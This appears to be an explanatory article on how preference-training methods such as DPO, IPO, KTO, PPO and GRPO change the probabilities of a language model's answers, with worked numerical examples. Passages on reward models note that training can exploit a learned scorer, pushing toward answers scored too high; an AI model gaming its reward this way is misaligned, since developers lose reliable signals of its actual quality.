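# How gradient training raises or lowers the probability of a language model's preferred answers

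## What the model computes and what a preference pair tells it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already produces fluent text, collect prompts with two or more answers of unequal quality, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. They need this stage because learning to predict the next word on a large body of text does not by itself produce a dependable assistant. The chapter on post-training in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) starts from this limit. To adjust the weights, a program uses calculus to work out how fast the probabilities of the two answers would change if each weight changed, and then moves each weight a little.

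### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each vocabulary token comes next. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) divides this computation into two parts. First, a neural network turns the tokens so far into a hidden state, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The unembedding matrix then converts the hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The matrix has one row per token, and each row is as long as the hidden state. A token's logit is calculated by multiplying its row by the hidden state entry by entry and adding up the products. A token whose row points in much the same direction as the hidden state tends to get a high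 logit.

Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one token's logit also lowers the probability of every other token. If the third logit rises from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same, the first token's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.58.

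A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer is "Not yet", with two tokens, and the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt and "yet" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt and "Not". The answer's probability is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.69 plus −1.61, or about −2.30. This sum is the answer's log-probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

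The sum of log-probabilities is easier to work with than the product of probabilities. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is awkward for a computer to store, while its log-probability is about −208. Each token also adds its own term to any later calculation. But longer answers have more negative terms, so a long, good answer will usually have a lower log-probability than a short, bad one.

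### Slopes, steps and fixed text

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which some quantity changes as that weight changes while the others stay fixed. In training, the quantity is a loss, a number that developers define so that lower is better. The simplest loss for an example answer is its log-probability with the sign flipped, which is 2.30 for "Not yet".

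Suppose the slope of this loss for one weight is 3, so a tiny increase in the weight raises the loss by three times as much. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.37. This change alone should lower the loss by about 0.09, which raises the probability of "Not yet" from 0.100 to roughly 0.109. All the other weights move in the same step, each according to its own slope. The slopes change as the weights do, so the estimate is accurate only for small moves, and training takes many small steps, computing a new gradient for each.

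Generating text does not fit this scheme well. A program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A slight change to one weight either leaves the drawn token the same or replaces it with a different one, with no slope in between. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites this discreteness in explaining why developers cannot simply differentiate the average score of a model's generated answers and usually turn to reinforcement learning.

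This problem does not arise when the answer already exists. In a procedure called teacher forcing, the program feeds the model a stored answer and reads, at every position, the probability the model assigns to the next stored token, regardless of which token the model would have generated there. In the example, the 0.2 for "yet" is its probability given "Not", even if the model's most probable opening was "Soon". The text stays fixed while its probability varies smoothly with the weights, so no derivative has to pass through the choice of tokens. Policy-gradient methods sample new answers from the model during training, but once an answer has a score, the program also treats it as fixed text and differentiates its log-probability.

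### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response (y+) and a rejected response (y−). It doesn't indicate which words made the preferred response better, or how much better it is.

The "better" answer in a preference pair is the one that the rater, whether a person or a model, judged better. Early comparisons came from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched two clips of a simulated agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as an even split. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data. For language models, the rater is now often another model. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement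 Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training, beginning with UltraFeedback, consist of answers that a strong model has rated. These ratings can be biased, and Lambert mentions GPT-4's length bias and its tendency to favour outputs that resemble its own.

Raters often give numerical scores, but building preference pairs discards most of that information. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on agents for long research tasks, uses a typical method. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task. The method pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones and keeps only the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored strictly higher, which leaves about 21,000 pairs. These pairs don't record how strong each preference was, so a pair scored 9 against 2 looks the same as one scored 6 against 5. Lambert counts this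 among the weaknesses of plain DPO, which trains directly on such pairs.

To get from choices back to numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is a softmax over the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. If answer 1 has a reward of 2 and answer 2 has a reward of 1, answer 1 is preferred about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the standard pipeline, a separate network called the reward model learns to output these rewards.

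The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that if the same amount is added to every reward for a prompt, the predicted preferences don't change. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether both answers to a prompt are good or both are poor. The probability of the recorded choice keeps rising as the reward difference in its favor grows, from 88% at a difference of 2 to over 99% at 5, so a single recorded choice sets no upper limit on the difference. Raters sometimes make mistakes even in easy cases, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human had answered at random.

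### Where the two answers come from

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model under training the policy. A preference pair is on-policy if the current model generated its answers, and off-policy if the answers came from another model, a person or an earlier version of the same model. Pairs that are on-policy at the start of training become slightly off-policy after the first update, so keeping the data on-policy requires generating new pairs as the model changes.

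On-policy answers usually have a higher probability under the model than off-policy answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared their probabilities before preference training on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two on-policy and two off-policy answers. The on-policy answer had the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the starting model. Differences in length may account for part of that, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, but the direction is no surprise, since a model mostly generates text to which it gives a high probability. Much of the training on off-policy pairs therefore adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model would rarely have produced.

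It is still unclear whether this hurts. Lambert describes the view around the release of Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, that at least some of the answers should come from the model being trained. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This choice is based on delta learning, the idea that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model generated them. Good results with such data suggest that on-policy answers are not strictly necessary, but they don't show how training changes the probability of text the model seldom generates.

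### The starting model and the reference model

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a next-word predictor before preference training. SFT raises the log-probability of example answers, as in the "Not yet" calculation, and uses no explicit rejected answers. The examples may come from a separate collection or be the preferred answers from the preference pairs. In the second case, SFT has already raised the probability of y+ before preference training starts.

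In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates the two answers that people compare. It also provides the starting weights for training, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model. With public datasets, the SFT model that generated the answers is sometimes unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

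The reference model is the baseline for measuring how training changes an answer's probability. If "Not yet" had a log-probability of −2.30 under the reference and has −1.90 under the current model, the change is +0.40, so the answer has become about 1.5 times as probable. At the start of training the two models are identical and all changes are zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also penalizes drift from the reference, because the reward model learned from answers like those of the SFT model and its scores become unreliable for very different text. The penalty, whose strength is set by a constant called beta, also helps keep the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the stored answers never change, a program can compute their reference log-probabilities once, before training, and look them up afterwards. According to Lambert, this reduces peak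 memory by 50%.

### Origins, and what a pair leaves open

Preference training uses methods that are older than language models. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way to adjust a network's weights repeatedly to shrink the gap between its actual and desired outputs. Their method used backpropagation, which computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward sweep and which several others had partly invented earlier. In many tasks nobody can supply the desired output, only a score for the network's output. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this case with a family of rules called REINFORCE, which multiply the gradient of an output's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. Christiano and colleagues replaced the ready-made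 reward with one learned from human comparisons, for Atari games and simulated robots. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published the version for language models that later papers cite as standard RLHF. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which rewrites the Bradley-Terry model as a loss on the answers' log-probabilities and needs no separate reward model. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

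The data for every method that learns from preference pairs records which answer is better but not how probable either answer should be. Suppose that y+ starts with a probability of 0.10 and y− with 0.05. Training might raise y+ to 0.20 and leave y− unchanged, or it might lower y+ to 0.04 and y− to 0.01. Either way, the preferred answer ends up four times as probable as the rejected one, so a loss that depends only on the margin between their log-probabilities has the same value in both cases. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's log-probability during otherwise successful training. In the second case, the combined probability of the two answers falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the lost 0.10 goes to other answers, about which the pair contains no information.

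## Turning scores into a push on each answer

The training method has to turn a preference pair, or an answer's score, into a push on each answer, up or down and of a definite strength. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey they have kept updating into 2026, write the updates of all the common methods in the same form:

change in weights = learning rate × sum over answers of (coefficient × gradient of the answer's log-probability).

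The gradient depends only on the model and the text of the answer, and the training method sets the coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes the answer's log-probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and a coefficient of zero leaves the answer out of the update. SFT gives every example answer a coefficient of 1. In rejection fine-tuning, developers sample several answers from the SFT model and give the correct ones a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. Neither method pushes an answer down directly. Preference training does, and its methods differ mainly in how large they make the upward and downward pushes and when those pushes shrink.

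### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF. If Δ(y) is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, that goal is to maximize the average of r(y) − beta × Δ(y) over the answers the model generates. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result about this goal: the best possible model is a reweighted version of the reference,

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z,

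where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With beta at 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's gains a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, on it.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = beta × Δ(y) + beta × log Z, and Z is the same for all answers to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, Z cancels:

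r(y+) − r(y−) = beta × (Δ(y+) − Δ(y−)) = m.

This is the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the sigmoid function. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m).

At the start of training m is 0, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, derives the gradient with the chain rule. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of m is beta times the gradient of log p(y+) minus beta times the gradient of log p(y−). Multiplying the two parts gives the gradient of the loss, and gradient descent reverses its sign. The coefficients are therefore

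+beta × σ(−m) on the preferred answer and −beta × σ(−m) on the rejected one.

With beta at 0.1, both pushes start at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. When the log-ratio difference, Δ(y+) − Δ(y−), reaches 20, m is 2 and the pushes shrink to about 0.012. At a difference of 50 they are below 0.001, but they never reach zero. If the model instead moves toward the rejected answer and the difference falls to −20, the pushes grow to 0.088, though they can never exceed beta.

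The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the opposite choice, using the rewards implied by the current weights. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly therefore get the strongest pushes. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without this factor, in which the push never shrinks, and found that it can cause the language model to degenerate.

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small changes per token can produce a difference of 20. If both answers have 300 tokens, the difference reaches 20 when the average token of y+ becomes about 3% more probable and the average token of y− about 3% less. The coefficients would be the same if the log-probability of y+ had instead fallen by 5 and that of y− by 25, since the loss depends only on m.

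Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the initial push five times as strong, at 0.25, but the push falls to about 0.00002 when the difference reaches 20. With a large beta, the push therefore moves the pair apart quickly and then almost stops, which is how DPO limits drift from the reference without a separate penalty.

### Losses with a stopping point

DPO's push never reaches zero, so if the rater made a mistake, DPO keeps pushing in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues mention an extension of DPO for noisy labels, which gives weight ε to the possibility that the recorded choice is wrong. The coefficient on y+ then becomes beta × (σ(−m) − ε). If ε is 0.1, the push stops at a margin of about 2.2 and reverses beyond it. When beta is 0.1, that margin corresponds to a log-ratio difference of about 22.

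Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets the stopping point directly. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), its developers were concerned that DPO, having dropped the separate reward model, had also lost a source of regularization and could end up with a model that always gives the same answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains the problem in terms of size: DPO's implied reward has no bound, so it can outweigh the penalty for drifting from the reference. The IPO loss is a squared distance from a target,

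loss = (Δ(y+) − Δ(y−) − 1/(2 × beta))².

With beta at 0.1, the target log-ratio difference is 5. Differentiating the square gives a coefficient on y+ of 2 × (5 − difference), and the coefficient on y− has the opposite sign.

| Log-ratio difference | DPO coefficient on y+ | IPO coefficient on y+ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | +0.088 | +50 |
| 0 | +0.050 | +10 |
| 5 | +0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.027 | −10 |
| 20 | +0.012 | −30 |

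The two columns can be compared by how their values change, but not by their absolute sizes, because developers choose the learning rate separately for each loss and the usual optimizer, Adam, also rescales the push. IPO's push falls to zero at 5 and then reverses, pulling the two answers back together more strongly the further they are past that point.

IPO's fixed target has its own weakness because it is measured relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference favours the rejected answer by more than the target, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. For example, suppose y+ starts with a log-probability of −60, y− starts with −50, and the target is 5. Training then stops pushing once the gap has shrunk from 10 to 5, when the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the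 preferred one.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, note that the TRL training library's IPO implementation averages log-probabilities over tokens, and that IPO's developers later said this averaging works better. The target then applies to the per-token average instead of the whole answer's total, so the same beta requires a far larger change.

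### Length correction and unpaired answers

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and defines an answer's reward as beta times its average log-probability per token. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this makes the ranking of answers in training match their ranking by the probabilities the model uses to generate text, which DPO often fails to do. SimPO also subtracts a constant, gamma, from the reward difference before applying the sigmoid, so the push stays strong until the preferred answer's reward leads by about gamma. Beyond that point the push shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas IPO's push reaches zero at its target.

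The averaging makes the two coefficients unequal. If s is the sigmoid factor, they are +beta × s / (length of y+) and −beta × s / (length of y−). If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the downward coefficient is twice the upward one. This offsets the larger number of tokens summed in the preferred answer's gradient. Omitting the reference model also saves memory, although *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can save as much by storing the reference log-probabilities.

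KTO, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, does not need pairs. Its data consists of single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable", such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses relative to a reference point. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, KTO compares each answer's Δ(y) with a baseline z, the model's average drift from the reference on that prompt. If the program treats z as a constant, the coefficient is

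± weight × beta × σ(u) × σ(−u), where u = beta × (Δ(y) − z),

with a plus sign for desirable answers and a minus sign for undesirable ones. The two labels have separate weights, which developers can use to balance uneven data. With a weight of 1 and beta at 0.1, the push is 0.025 when Δ(y) equals the baseline and about 0.010 when it is 20 above or below. KTO's push therefore fades on both sides, while DPO's is strongest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. That may help when some labels are mistaken, but it also means that KTO pushes only weakly on a good answer that the model has come to find very unlikely.

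### The policy-gradient form

The losses above work on stored answers. Policy-gradient methods start from the average score of the answers the model would generate, which is the sum over all answers of p(y) × r(y). Only p(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient of this average is the sum of r(y) × (gradient of p(y)). A standard identity from calculus says that the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y). The gradient of the average score is therefore

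the sum over all answers of p(y) × r(y) × (gradient of log p(y)).

Because each term has the weight p(y), this is an average over answers sampled from the model. A program can estimate it by sampling a few answers, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its score, and averaging the results. This doesn't require the gradient of the score, so the scorer can be a person, a neural network or a program that runs unit tests.

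This simplest version of REINFORCE uses the raw score as the coefficient, which makes the updates noisy. If two answers score 101 and 100, both get a strong push up, and the small difference between them is hard to detect. Subtracting the same number, called a baseline, from every score reduces the noise. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

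If two sampled answers score 1 and 0 and the baseline is 0.5, their coefficients are +0.5 and −0.5. If the baseline is the average score of the sampled answers and both score 1 or both score 0, the coefficients are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers. This gives coefficients of +1 and −1 when the two answers score 1 and 0, and zero when their scores are equal.

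With one better and one worse answer, this looks much like DPO, with a push up and an equal push down. But the size of the push depends on the gap between the scores. Scores of 9 and 2 give pushes of ±3.5, and scores of 6 and 5 give ±0.5, whereas DPO treats the two pairs alike. The push also doesn't shrink as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. During training, the model generates the worse answer less often, and updates stop when all the sampled answers to a prompt score the same.

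The RLHF penalty for drift changes the coefficient to r(y) − beta × Δ(y), minus the baseline, where Δ(y) is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. If beta is 0.1 and the log-probability has risen by 4, the penalty lowers the coefficient by 0.4. At the optimum, r(y) − beta × Δ(y) is the same for every answer, so every advantage is zero. DPO rearranges this equation to express the reward in terms of probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but they take different steps toward it and learn from different answers.

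### What clipping and group normalization do

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. PPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage at each token by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1.

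PPO also clips, which means it sets a token's coefficient to zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above an upper limit, say 1.2, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below a lower limit, say 0.8. A token that started at 0.50 thus stops getting an upward push once it passes 0.60. Clipping doesn't push the probability back, so updates from other tokens and answers can still carry it past the limit. If the ratio is above 1.2 and the advantage is negative, PPO keeps the coefficient because it moves the token back toward its old probability. Because the limit applies to the ratio, a rare token can gain only a little probability before its upward push stops. For example, a token that starts at 0.01 loses its push at 0.012.

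PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second trained network that predicts the score from the text so far. The advantage can therefore differ from token to token within an answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of answers, and GRPO computes each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

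With two answers that score 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 9 and 2, or 6 and 5, give the same advantages. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the strength of the preference, which the plain policy gradient had kept. In larger groups, the division gives more weight to rare outcomes. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. Without the division, the single correct answer would get +0.875, compared with +0.5 for each correct answer in the evenly split group, so the division widens the gap between hard and medium prompts. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable, and some later versions leave the division out.

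GRPO also handles drift from the reference model separately, by adding beta × (p_ref/p − 1) to each token's coefficient, where p_ref and p are the token's probabilities under the reference and current models. This term is −0.5 × beta for a token that has become twice as probable as under the reference, and +beta for one that has become half as probable.

### Cost, fresh answers and the source of the score

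The main argument for the pairwise losses is that they are simple and need little compute, since training requires neither text generation nor a reward model. Wang and colleagues note that PPO in its usual RLHF form keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model but needs several answers per prompt. It also doesn't need a reward model if an automatic checker scores the answers, or a reference model if the drift penalty is removed. In this setup, generating the answers accounts for much of the extra compute GRPO needs compared with DPO.

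Fresh answers show what the model currently gets wrong. According to Lambert, researchers who expect DPO-like methods to have a lower ceiling than reinforcement learning most often cite DPO's tendency to lower both probabilities, followed by these methods' reliance on answers from earlier or other models. Online versions of DPO address the second problem by generating new pairs during training, which gives up part of DPO's compute savings. But a policy gradient that relies on fresh answers can't learn from a prompt the model never answers correctly, because all the scores are equal and there is no update, while a stored pair can contain a correct answer from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues describe a hybrid method that uses SFT on such prompts and reinforcement learning on the rest.

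*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) complicates the case for using the model's own answers. The researchers used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On code tasks, the preferred answers were correct solutions from GPT-4o, and the researchers varied only the source of the rejected answers, which were all wrong. In all 18 configurations on code, rejected answers from a smaller frozen model led to better results than the trained model's own wrong answers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average success rate on held-out coding problems rose from 59.7% with its own rejected answers to 63.3% with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers suggest that a model's own mistakes often share so much with the correct answer that little contrast remains. The results concern DPO on tasks with checkable answers and a strong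 teacher. They weaken the claim that rejected answers must be fresh, but they don't show how DPO with such pairs compares with a policy gradient.

In policy-gradient methods, any error in the score carries into the coefficient, so training pushes the model toward answers whose scores are too high. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment from Anthropic's 2022 study of RLHF in which the researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized language models against the first and evaluated them with the second. The two reward models agreed early in training, but at high rewards the first scored the answers higher than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. DPO avoids this feedback loop because it trains on a fixed set of answers, though errors in the preference labels still affect its updates.

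Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO are inconclusive. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and did at least as well in summarization and dialogue, but they tested only fairly small models. Lambert considers the choice among DPO's variants far less important than the starting model and the data.

### What developers of open models use

DPO spread quickly after its release in May 2023, though Lambert notes an initial delay while people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert's list of models trained with DPO or a variant includes Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B. By 2025, GRPO had become prominent in training open reasoning models. Wang and colleagues summarize the technical reports of four model families from that year, all of which used GRPO or a modified form of it.

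DeepSeek's developers trained R1 in four stages that alternated SFT and GRPO. In the first GRPO stage they used only rule-based scores, such as whether the final answer was right, and avoided neural reward models because training might exploit them. In the last stage they added scores for helpfulness and safety from preference-based reward models. The Qwen 3 team also used GRPO with automatic checks for reasoning, on only 3,995 problems. They reported that the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. In a later stage they combined rules with model-based scores. For the smaller models, they mostly used distillation from the larger ones, which took about a tenth of the GPU time for comparable gains.

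Olmo 3's training used both kinds of method, with SFT first, then DPO and then a variant of GRPO. The variant discards groups in which all answers score the same and draws new ones to fill the batch. It has no drift penalty and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Its upper clipping limit is further from 1 than its lower one, so the probability of a promising token can rise further. Mistral made several of the same changes for Magistral, but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

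Developers still use pairwise losses alongside policy gradients. Olmo 3, for example, was trained with DPO on broad preference data, then with a policy gradient on tasks where a program can produce the score. Research on both methods has continued in 2026. Cai and colleagues ran experiments on DPO, and ScaleRL is a training recipe that builds on GRPO and is based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Neither is a report on a released model, so they indicate what researchers are working on rather than which methods were used to train the open models of 2026.

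## Passing the push back to every weight

The coefficient sets how strongly an update pushes on an answer as a whole, but the update has to change billions of separate weights. How far and in which direction each weight moves depends on the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which contains one slope for each weight. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass. Estimating them one at a time, by changing a weight slightly, running the model again and comparing the two log-probabilities, would take billions of runs per update.

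In the forward pass, the program computes the answer's log-probability and keeps the intermediate results. In the backward pass, it works from the log-probability toward the input, applying the chain rule at each operation. It carries an error signal, a vector of the log-probability's slopes with respect to each number the network computed at that point. A positive entry means that raising the corresponding number would make the answer more probable. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes this vector as the hidden state of the backward pass, but it differentiates the loss instead of the log-probability, which reverses every sign.

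Each operation uses the error signal at its output to compute slopes for its own weights and an error signal at its input for the preceding operation. Multiplying the first error signal by 0.05 multiplies every slope in the network by 0.05, so the program can apply the coefficient at the start. For a rejected answer, the coefficient is negative, so every slope changes sign.

### The error signal at the logits

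A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If the token's own logit rises slightly, its log-probability rises by 1 − p times as much, where p is the token's current probability. If another token's logit rises slightly, the log-probability falls by that rise times the other token's probability. The error signal at the logits is therefore a vector with 1 at the answer's token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities.

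A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, which are "No" (the preferred answer), "Never" (the rejected answer) and "Yes". The words come from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, but the numbers in this example are invented. After the prompt, the hidden state is (−2, 12).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 10 | 0.787 |
| Never | (2, 1) | 8 | 0.107 |
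| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | 8 | 0.107 |

In the order of the table, the error signal for "No" is (0.213, −0.107, −0.107), and the one for "Never" is (−0.787, 0.893, −0.107). Each signal's entries add up to zero because raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The signal for "Never" is much larger because the model gives that token a low probability. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, its entry is only 0.01, so the token has little effect on the weights whatever the coefficient.

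On its first step, DPO multiplies the signal for "No" by +0.05 and the signal for "Never" by −0.05. The model predicts both tokens from the same hidden state, so the same three probabilities appear in both signals and cancel when the signals are added. The sum is 0.05 × (1, −1, 0), which pushes the logit for "No" up and the logit for "Never" down by the same amount, with no push on the logit for "Yes".

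A longer answer has one such error signal per token. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) derives the whole backward pass of a small GPT-like network by hand and notes that the targets are the input text shifted by one token. The error signal for an answer's first token therefore starts at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts that token. Earlier prompt positions have no error signal of their own at the logits, because the answer's log-probability contains no terms for the prompt's tokens.

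### A DPO step on the unembedding matrix alone

Each weight in a token's unembedding row multiplies one entry of the hidden state, and that entry is the slope of the token's logit with respect to the weight. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-probability is

(error signal at the token) × (hidden-state entry).

For the whole matrix, this gives the outer product of the two vectors, a grid with one row per vocabulary token and one column per hidden-state entry. If the answer has several tokens, the program computes one grid for each and adds them up.

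In the toy model, the grids for the two answers and their difference are as follows.

| Row | Slopes of log p(No) | Slopes of log p(Never) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−0.43, 2.56) | (1.57, −9.44) | (−2, 12) |
| Never | (0.21, −1.28) | (−1.79, 10.72) | (2, −12) |
| Yes | (0.21, −1.28) | (0.21, −1.28) | (0, 0) |

The difference is the hidden state in the "No" row, the hidden state with its sign flipped in the "Never" row, and zero in the "Yes" row. Suppose developers train only this matrix and take one DPO step by plain gradient descent, with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02. The coefficient is 0.05, so each weight changes by 0.001 (0.02 × 0.05) times its entry in the last column. The "No" row changes from (1, 1) to (0.998, 1.012), and the "Never" row from (2, 1) to (2.002, 0.988).

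The model multiplies these small changes by the hidden state again when it recomputes the logits. The squared length of the hidden state is 4 + 144 = 148, so the logit of "No" rises by 0.148 and the logit of "Never" falls by 0.148. The logits become 10.148, 7.852 and 8.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.787 | 0.821 | +0.043 |
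| Never | 0.107 | 0.083 | −0.253 |
| Yes | 0.107 | 0.096 | −0.105 |

The probability of the preferred answer rises and that of the rejected one falls, as expected. The probability of "Yes" also falls, although neither its row nor its logit has changed, because the sum of the exponentials has grown. The log-ratio difference is now 0.296, so the margin is about 0.03 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.678. Most of the growth in the margin comes from the drop in the probability of "Never", even though the two logits moved by equal amounts.

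Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with one pair of single-token answers and a fixed hidden state, training can never lower the preferred answer's probability. In the example, the probability of "No" depends only on how far its logit is above each of the others. The step raises the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" and leaves the rest unchanged, so every gap grows and "No" becomes more likely. The guarantee no longer holds once training can also change the hidden state.

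Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to train only the unembedding matrix of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. For each personality trait or belief, the preferred answer was "Yes" for the 500 statements that matched it and "No" for the 500 that did not.

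Because the update is an outer product, each matching statement adds its hidden state to the "Yes" row and each non-matching statement subtracts its own. If a matching statement has the hidden state (3, 10) and a non-matching one has (1, 10), together they add (2, 0), and the part they share cancels. Over the whole dataset, the first update is proportional to the average hidden state of the matching statements minus that of the others. Im and Li call the distance between these averages distinguishability. Across five traits, the loss fell faster and the weights moved further when distinguishability was higher. When they trained two traits together, the loss fell faster for the trait whose own difference in averages aligned better with the combined update. All the pairs started with the same coefficient, so the difference in learning speed came from the hidden states.

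### Through the MLP and the residual stream

The rest of the network receives its error signal through the hidden state. Raising one entry of the hidden state changes each token's logit in proportion to the matching entry in that token's row. To get the slope, the program multiplies each row by the error signal at that token and adds up the results. For a single token, this gives the token's row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. For the toy pair, the averages cancel, leaving the "No" row minus the "Never" row, (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0), so lowering the first entry of the hidden state widens the gap between the two answers.

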